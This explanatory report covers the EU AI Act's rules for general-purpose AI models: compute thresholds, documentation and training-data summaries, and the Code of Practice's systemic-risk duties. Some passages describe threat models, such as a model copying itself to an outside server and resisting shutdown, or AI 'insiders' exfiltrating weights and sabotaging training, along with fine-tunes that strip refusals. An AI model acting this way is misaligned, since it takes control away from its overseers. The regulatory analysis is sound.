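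Counting the discarded attempts can push a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model, which has already used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, has it generate 20 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the best 5 trillion. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the attempts uses 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The training uses another 2.1 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.12 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the attempts it kept, it would report 9.1 × 10^24 and stay below.

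This share was very large in some older systems. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 500 times as much compute to generate each move as to train on it.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, gets lighter treatment. A company could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, use it to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and release only the smaller one. The compute used to generate non-public training data with the parent counts toward the smaller model's total, but the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent does not. The smaller model may have learned abilities from the parent that its own total doesn't reflect.

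Erben and colleagues advised against counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data, since a developer can reuse the data for other models and it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. They acknowledged that Recital 111 of the Act says to include synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital. The Commission's exception for public data gives a company just above the compute threshold an odd incentive to publish its synthetic data, since doing so could lower its total.

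### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start from that estimate. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking compute through later training, including after release. The developer in the reinforcement-learning example would have to notify the Commission once it planned enough extra training to cross the threshold.

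The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider reached it. If a provider fails to submit a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider.

This timing is in tension with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before a model reaches the market. A company with no plans to release a model could argue that it need not notify the Commission when training begins. The Commission's approach works best for companies that already intend to sell the model, which is the usual reason to spend so much on training it.

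### Arguing that a model has no systemic risk

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52(2), the provider can try to rebut this presumption in its notification, but it has to supply the evidence.

Benchmark results are the most obvious evidence. If training has not finished, the provider can forecast them from smaller runs. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, training data, context length and expected use of tools. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to make its case than the Californian company at 3 × 10^25.

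Safeguards do not help at this stage. If the Californian company trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the Commission would still regard the model as presenting systemic risk, because the underlying ability remains. The company could use the refusals later, as part of its risk mitigation.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If it plans to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

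The Commission reads "most advanced" as a level of capability that changes over time. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it two years later, so a company that trains a similar model today can more easily rebut the presumption of systemic risk. It is less clear whether the provider of the older model can use the same argument. Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments with the notification, and Article 52(5) provides for later reassessment only where the Commission designated the model. The Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information after notification, which gives the provider of an older model some room to submit new results.

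### Strong models below the line

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models at programming and scientific reasoning. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) classifies it as a model with systemic risk, because the legal test is capability, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Article 52(1) would then require the developer to notify the Commission.

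The European Commission takes a narrower view. It says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model as posing systemic risk. This gives developers a clear rule but leaves the Commission to find highly capable models below the threshold.

It can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

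- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

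The 10,000-user presumption covers only one of these criteria, so a popular but mediocre chatbot model doesn't automatically have systemic risk. For the developer's 70-billion-parameter model, the best evidence would be how its results on difficult tasks, including with tools, compare with those of the leading models under the same conditions. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

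Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider, so a strong model may be on the market for months without the extra duties. At least six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

### Modified models

The European Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

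Suppose the Lisbon company downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

The company first fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of CVs and job advertisements. This takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8) = 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.001% of the original training compute. The threshold is 25,000 times higher, so the company remains only a downstream provider. Almost any fine-tune that a small company can afford will also fall below the threshold.

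A larger company trains the same model on another 6 trillion tokens of text in European languages. That takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original training compute, so the company becomes the provider of the new model. Its duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

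If a company doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The lower threshold is very low for a large model. Someone who modified the 70-billion-parameter model without knowing how much data it was trained on would cross it after about 79 billion tokens, while someone who knew could use 5 trillion.

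#### Gaps in the one-third rule

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines do not settle whether several smaller modifications should be counted together. It cites the emphasis on a model's life cycle and on cumulative compute, which would favour doing so.

The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become the provider under the indicative criterion. The original developer's own model is still below the threshold. It is unclear who, if anyone, should notify the Commission.

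Even a short fine-tune, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, may remove a model's refusals and make dangerous abilities available to anyone who downloads it. That could be a significant change in systemic risk, which is the European Commission's own test. Yet the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third compute threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The Commission's reasoning partly addresses this problem. It adopted the threshold because an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee and plan for small ones.

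### A biology model: ESM3

Users of the protein-design model ESM3 supply part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. ESM3 has versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* gives the training compute of the smallest version of ESM3 as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper also reports 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens for that version, which imply about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure is 165 times higher and would be plausible only for the version with 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can copy, is therefore probably well below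 the threshold.

All three versions also fail the other half of the criterion, because they neither read nor write human language. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission's examples of out-of-scope models include one trained specifically on "physical systems", which resembles ESM3 fairly closely.

One can still argue that ESM3 is covered. It can predict a protein's structure, identify its function and design new proteins, which a biologist would regard as distinct tasks, and Article 3(63) does not require the tasks to come from different fields. But if versatility within one field were enough, many specialised scientific models would become general-purpose. Recital 99 also suggests that lawmakers had broader models in mind, since its examples are generative models for text, audio, images and video.

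Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider in a designation, but the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. The wording could help it designate a language model that also works with proteins, but not a pure protein model that fails the general-purpose test. The paper's conclusion therefore holds despite the error in its compute figure, and is stronger for the downloadable version.

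Researchers disagree about how much biological tools add to the risk of an attack. Covering ESM3 would need both evidence on that question and a change in the guidelines or the law.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under the guidelines, a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff is still placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

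Chapter V would apply if the Californian company used an unreleased model to decide which European applicants to hire, because this would affect the applicants' rights. It would also apply if the company's customer service in the EU could not run without the model. If a few researchers only studied the model's behaviour, the research and development exemptions would probably cover it.

The most important cases fall between these examples. Suppose the company's engineers use the unreleased model to write most of the code for a product they sell in Europe, or to generate training data for a smaller model that they release. The company could argue that the internal model is useful but not essential, since people could do the same work more slowly. A regulator could reply that the product would not exist in its present form without the model. Neither the Act nor the European Commission defines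 "essential". In its FAQ, the Commission says that internal use counts "at least" in these two situations, which leaves room for others.

This uncertainty matters for safety because a model can pose some systemic risks without being publicly released. Thieves could steal its weights, or it could cause damage through the company's own computers. If the model falls outside Chapter V, the Act does not require its developer to assess those risks.

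### Whether compute is a good measure

Erben and colleagues say compute has other advantages besides being available early. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's weights, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies with large budgets. It also tracks general ability reasonably well. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text.

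The relationship between training compute and ability is much weaker for particular skills. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% extra compute. A model can also perform better when it spends longer reasoning about each question, and the threshold does not count compute used after release. As developers rely more on these methods, training compute is likely to become a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities.

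#### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, but these are forecasts and cannot serve as a count. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. That list should provide an official number, though it will leave out models whose providers rebut the presumption.

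The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold about every eighteen months, so a fixed compute threshold soon covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

#### Proposed alternatives

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute.

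A higher threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models and so changes as they improve. It would suit the Act poorly if the aim were to catch every model that could help an amateur make a weapon. Training becomes more efficient each year, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and a threshold with that aim would have to fall. If the threshold were raised, the presumption would no longer cover the Californian company's model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whether or not its abilities were dangerous, and the Commission would have to rely more on designation.

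*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but proposes adding an alternative based on capabilities. It concedes that providers cannot yet rely fully on benchmarks, because models soon reach the top scores and there is no standard way to run the tests. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would also have a reason to test its model badly, for instance without the tools that customers will give it.

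For now, it is probably best to keep using compute to determine which models require notification, and to use evidence of capabilities to settle disputed cases. The Act already allows this through rebuttal and designation. Both depend on tests of whether a model matches the most advanced models, and the Commission has not yet specified which tests it will accept.

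## What every provider of a general-purpose model must document and publish

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, whether or not the model poses systemic risk, but only one of them requires a public document.

| Duty | Who gets the result | Applies to open-source models without systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
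| Information for companies that build on the model: Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Downstream providers | No |
| Copyright policy: Article 53(1)(c) | The provider's own staff; publication is optional | Yes |
| Summary of training content: Article 53(1)(d) | The public | Yes |

Article 54 adds that providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### Technical documentation for the authorities

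According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the first part of the documentation describes the finished model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence.

The second part covers how the provider made the model. The provider must describe its training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them. It must state where its data came from, how much there was, how it cleaned and filtered the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must also report training compute, training time and energy consumption.

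Complete documentation needs reasons as well as facts. A provider that removed duplicates, for example, could explain that it removed pages sharing most of their text with another page because the model had begun to recite them. The AI Office's engineers can then question that choice. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk, and models with systemic risk need a further section on evaluations and adversarial testing.

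Signatories of the Code of Practice use its Model Documentation Form, which covers the contents of both annexes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form also includes compute and energy for running the model as well as training it. Signatories complete the form before release, keep it up to date and store it for at least ten years. They have to send it to the AI Office only if the Office requests it, and officials who receive it must keep trade secrets confidential.

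### Information for downstream providers

The European Commission's *Annex XII* repeats most of the description of the finished model. It adds details that an engineer needs for integration, such as compatible software versions and maximum input length. It leaves out compute, energy, the reasons for design choices and the methods for detecting bias.

The omission of bias matters to the Lisbon company because it will have to check its CV-screening tool for bias once the high-risk duties apply. Annex XII entitles it to know only the type and provenance of the Californian company's data and how that data was curated. But Article 53(1)(b) also requires the Californian company to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's limitations and meet their own duties. The Lisbon company could argue that this information includes any known tendency of the model to rank people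 unfairly.

The Californian company could reply that the same paragraph protects its trade secrets. Test results would probably satisfy both sides, because they can reveal a limitation without revealing the training data. For example, the company could report how often the model changed its ranking when testers changed only the name on a CV.

Under the Code, signatories publish contact details for such requests and normally answer within 14 days. If the Californian company refuses, the Lisbon company can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

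### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The policy must explain how the provider finds and obeys these reservations, including through state-of-the-art technology.

The Code's copyright chapter turns this into rules for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The main ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, are that crawlers may not get around paywalls, must avoid websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. Signatories must also reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

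Robots.txt works for publishers that control their own websites, but it does little for a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site, because only the newspaper can edit the file. An opt-out added today also doesn't affect pages that a crawler copied last year. The Code requires signatories to follow other widely accepted signals as well, but a signal attached to a single work helps only if it stays attached when someone copies the work to another site.

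The Act does not require providers to publish their copyright policy, though the Code encourages them to publish a summary. The Commission's first requests to leading developers, in August 2026, covered copyright as well as safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The public summary of training content

The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three parts: general information, data sources, and the measures the provider took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It does not have to cover documents that a model looks up while answering a user, unless the model learns from them.

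The amount of detail depends on the source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages crawled by or for the provider | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of content; the top 10% of domains |
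| User data | Whether it came from conversations with the model or from other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
| Anything else, such as human-labelled data | A short description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (such as text) that the provider used. If the Californian company trained on 15 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 450 billion tokens, so the company would not have to name a collection of pirated books that contained 400 billion.

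The total amount of data appears only as a broad range. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000.

The list of domains is the most useful part for website owners, but MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope. "Top 10%" could mean the tenth of all domains that supplied the most content, or the few large domains that together supplied a tenth of the content. The first reading fits the template better because small companies may list 5% of domains or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, and a limit of 1,000 would seldom matter if the list covered only a few large domains.

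The list covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A provider that downloads Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, reports it as a public dataset and lists no domains for it. A website owner can still search the archive for their site, but only if the provider named the edition it used.

The provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

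### A sample for an invented model

Suppose the Californian company trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips for 87 days. Its entries might look like this.

| Entry | Sample answer | Who can see it | Hard to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, 200 billion parameters | Authorities, downstream providers | No |
| Maximum input | 256,000 tokens | Downstream providers | No |
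| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, plus 1.2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data | Authorities | **Yes**: depends on what counts |
| Training time | 87 days | Authorities | No |
| Energy | 31 GWh, final training run only | Authorities | **Yes** |
| Bias checks | Swapped names and pronouns in 20,000 test prompts | Authorities | **Yes**: no agreed test |
| Amount of text | 25 trillion tokens | Authorities; the public sees "more than 10 trillion" | No |
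| Public datasets | Common Crawl, with the edition and a link | Public | No |
| Licensed data | Yes, text | Public | No |
| Own crawler | Name, dates and 200,000 of 2 million domains | Public | **Partly**: filtering changes each domain's share |
| User data | Yes, conversations with the company's chatbot | Public | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text from an unreleased model | Public | **Partly**: crawled pages also contain AI-generated text |
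| Opt-outs | Own crawler obeyed robots.txt | Public | **Yes** for data that others collected |

The energy figure assumes that each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. At that rate, 10,000 chips running for 2,088 hours use about 31 gigawatt-hours. A company with its own data centre could check this against its meters, but one that rents chips may not have the readings.

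If the provider does not know the model's energy consumption, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from compute. The result is imprecise. A provider that knew only the compute, the chips' power use and their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second would have to guess their utilisation. Its estimate would be 63 gigawatt-hours if it assumed 20% utilisation and 21 gigawatt-hours if it assumed 60%.

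Annex XI also does not specify whether to count failed runs, synthetic data or customers' later use of the model, so two honest providers could report very different figures for similar models. The Commission can set common methods by delegated act, and a study it commissioned to develop a measurement framework is under way. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that a complete assessment would require data on computing resources, electricity and hardware. Researchers who measure data-centre energy use have an unusually clear opportunity to contribute to these methods.

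### The representative in the EU

The Californian company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places its model on the market there. Under the 2024 text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the company has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. The representative also keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests.

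A representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office an early warning, but the company chooses its own representative and will probably avoid a strict one. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative.

### Open-source models

In the amended text that the European Commission publishes, Article 53(2) sets two conditions for the open-source exemption. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence limited to research would probably not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and use.

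A provider that meets both conditions does not have to prepare the Annex XI documentation, supply the Annex XII information or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary and cooperate with the authorities.

Publishing a model replaces only some of the documents that the exemption lets its developer omit. Nobody can learn from the weights how much energy the developer used, which data it rejected or what its safety tests found. When a model poses systemic risk, the AI Office needs that information to judge whether the developer looked for serious dangers, so the exemption does not cover such models.

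The exemption for open models can end unexpectedly, because the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk after its release. Developers of strong open models should record compute, energy and data sources during training, even if they expect to be exempt.

If the Lisbon company builds its tool on an exempt model, Article 53 gives it no right to the Annex XII information. But Article 25(4), as worded, does not exempt open-source general-purpose models, so the developer of a free model could still owe the company a written agreement and technical help.

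### Models released before August 2025

Providers of these older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but many did not keep records of the information the template now requires. The European Commission lets them leave gaps in the summary if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but they must state and justify each gap.

The later deadline for older models also affects newer models built from them. A modified model's summary covers only the added data and links to the original model's summary if there is one. An older original may not have a summary until August 2027, so readers of the modified model's summary may learn nothing about most of the model's training data.

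### What studies of the summaries have found

Outsiders can check the public summaries but not the Annex XI documentation, which is confidential. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to do so. It divides the template into 242 questions and scores each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to important questions. It then calculates one score for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and one for usefulness (accessibility and comprehensibility).

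A search in January 2026 found only four summaries and one similar document, for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. In answer to a question about data sources, it stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

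Many more summaries appeared as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that two of the same researchers helped to build at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 by early December 2026 and had graded 64. Only 11 of the 64 earned an A or B for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or lower. Some of the grades are:

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
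|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha, Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The summaries received low grades because they omitted details and used vague wording. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider listed the domains it crawled. Most said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't name the edition. Some wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether they did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for instance, put its summaries on a general help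 page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, and an evaluator cannot detect a clear but false answer. They also favour companies with simple data. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, so it had little to disclose and scored well. Because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as required, a provider can lose marks without breaking the law. A missing domain list is stronger evidence of non-compliance than a C grade, because the template requires the list from any provider that trained on pages it crawled.

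The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. Some may not need a summary until 2027, if they count as versions of an older model.

### Trade secrets and usefulness

Developers treat their training data as one of their most valuable secrets. A rival that knew the exact mixture of sources and how a developer had filtered them could copy the results of years of experiments. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the summaries could also expose providers to legal claims in some jurisdictions.

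Rightsholders reply that a summary is of little use if it does not help them find out whether a company used their work. The Law Society of Ireland notes that they still have to prove in court that their work was used, and that the AI Office will not check individual works for them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for adopting the think tank's categories of data but replacing its proposed exact figures with broad ranges.

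The Commission tried to balance these interests by requiring more detail about some kinds of data than others. For example, it requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know their work is being used. That reasoning doesn't apply to private datasets that a developer buys from an intermediary without a licence from the rightsholders. The developer doesn't have to name such a dataset unless its existence is already public, so authors may not find out that their work was used without their permission.

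The secrecy argument is strong for mixtures and filters but weaker for domain names. A list of crawled websites doesn't reveal how much weight the developer gave each one or what the developer discarded, and website owners can often see the crawler in their server logs. The list could still reveal a valuable source that rivals had overlooked.

The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they crawled and used a particular domain, but this is voluntary. Making it compulsory would help a newspaper or photographer more than a precise token count would, and would reveal less than making providers publish their whole list of domains.

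It would help researchers much less. Someone studying why a model performs badly in Polish needs to know how much Polish text it learned from, but the template requires only a description of the languages. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a full account of a dataset's contents would leave out the practices and reasons that shaped it. Annex XI requires providers to record many of those reasons, but only the authorities can read them.

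## How providers must assess and manage systemic risk

The AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it
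- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The article does not specify which tests to run or how many days count as undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of this detail in the ten commitments of its safety and security chapter. The commitments set out a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but each company chooses its own limit.

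The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, which helps explain why it requires so much. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

### The framework

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework that divides each main risk into levels, called risk tiers, and lists the measures the company would need at each tier. The framework also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

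The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. If the Californian company notifies the Commission on 1 March, before its main training run, it has until 29 March to finish the framework. It must therefore set its risk tiers before it knows what the model can do. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

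During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as every additional 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. It must complete a full assessment before release, and repeat it if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The company reviews at least once a year after release whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

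### The risks every signatory must assess

| Risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials | Someone with little training uses the model to overcome problems that would have stopped them from making a toxin |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it |
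| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | A small gang uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in hundreds of companies |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers | A campaign uses thousands of personalised conversations to discourage people from voting |

For weapons and cyberattacks, systemic risk includes significantly lowering the barrier to entry. A model that only explains published knowledge could therefore pose this risk if its explanations let many more people carry out an attack.

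Providers must also search for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list examples to consider, including major accidents, threats to privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The provider then writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

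### What makes an evaluation rigorous

To analyse a risk, the company combines tests of the model with outside evidence, such as incident records and interviews with experts. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate".

The tests must meet three standards:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The company needs enough attempts to rule out chance, and must make sure the model did not see the answers during training.
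- *External validity* means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test.
- *Reproducibility* means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is often the hardest to show. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

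Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. They should be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and should give it the tools customers are likely to give it. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so the Code expects testers to have access, where appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

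### When outsiders must test the model

Both the company's own team and independent evaluators must test the model before release. The independent evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model evaluation, and must not depend on the company financially. Being paid for the work probably does not make them dependent, but getting most of their income from the company probably would.

If an early search finds no qualified evaluators, the company must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days.

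After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable to researchers, who might otherwise break a company's terms of use by testing its safeguards.

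#### Models similar to a safe one

The exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model covers both kinds of outside evaluation. The company must still carry out its own assessment. It compares the models separately for each risk and needs to show that:

- the new model creates no materially different risk scenario
- its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences
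- no other known difference would materially increase the risk

Suppose the Californian company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model and sells it through the same API. If its scores are lower, the exemption should be available. If the company publishes the smaller model's weights instead, users could remove its safeguards, so the exemption might not apply even with the same lower scores.

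The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without an assessment under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Small increases could also add up, because an exempt model can apparently become the reference for the next one. If ten successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the original. The rule against material increases in risk limits this, but it compares each model only with its own reference.

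### Risk tiers and safety margins

For each of the four main risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what it would do if the next model were more dangerous. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must add a safety margin when it compares a result with a tier. The margin should allow for the possibility that the model might improve after the test, that the testers might have missed some of its abilities, and that people might get around its safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

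If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict access to it or withdraw it. The company must also judge the overall risk, since several risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

### Safety and security measures

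Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to make a model safer, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, training it to refuse some requests, filtering its output and giving vetted users access first. The measures must suit the way the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's servers cannot filter the output of a model that people download and run themselves.

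The security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. At a minimum, the company must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If it expects better-funded attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, it must plan for them too. A developer of one of the most capable models should probably expect them.

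Security measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and limiting who can use the weights. "Insiders" include AI models that might try to copy their own weights or sabotage training, so the company must also isolate the environments where models run code.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. As downloadable models improve, this exemption will cover more of the models that companies keep on their own servers.

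### Model reports, responsibilities and records

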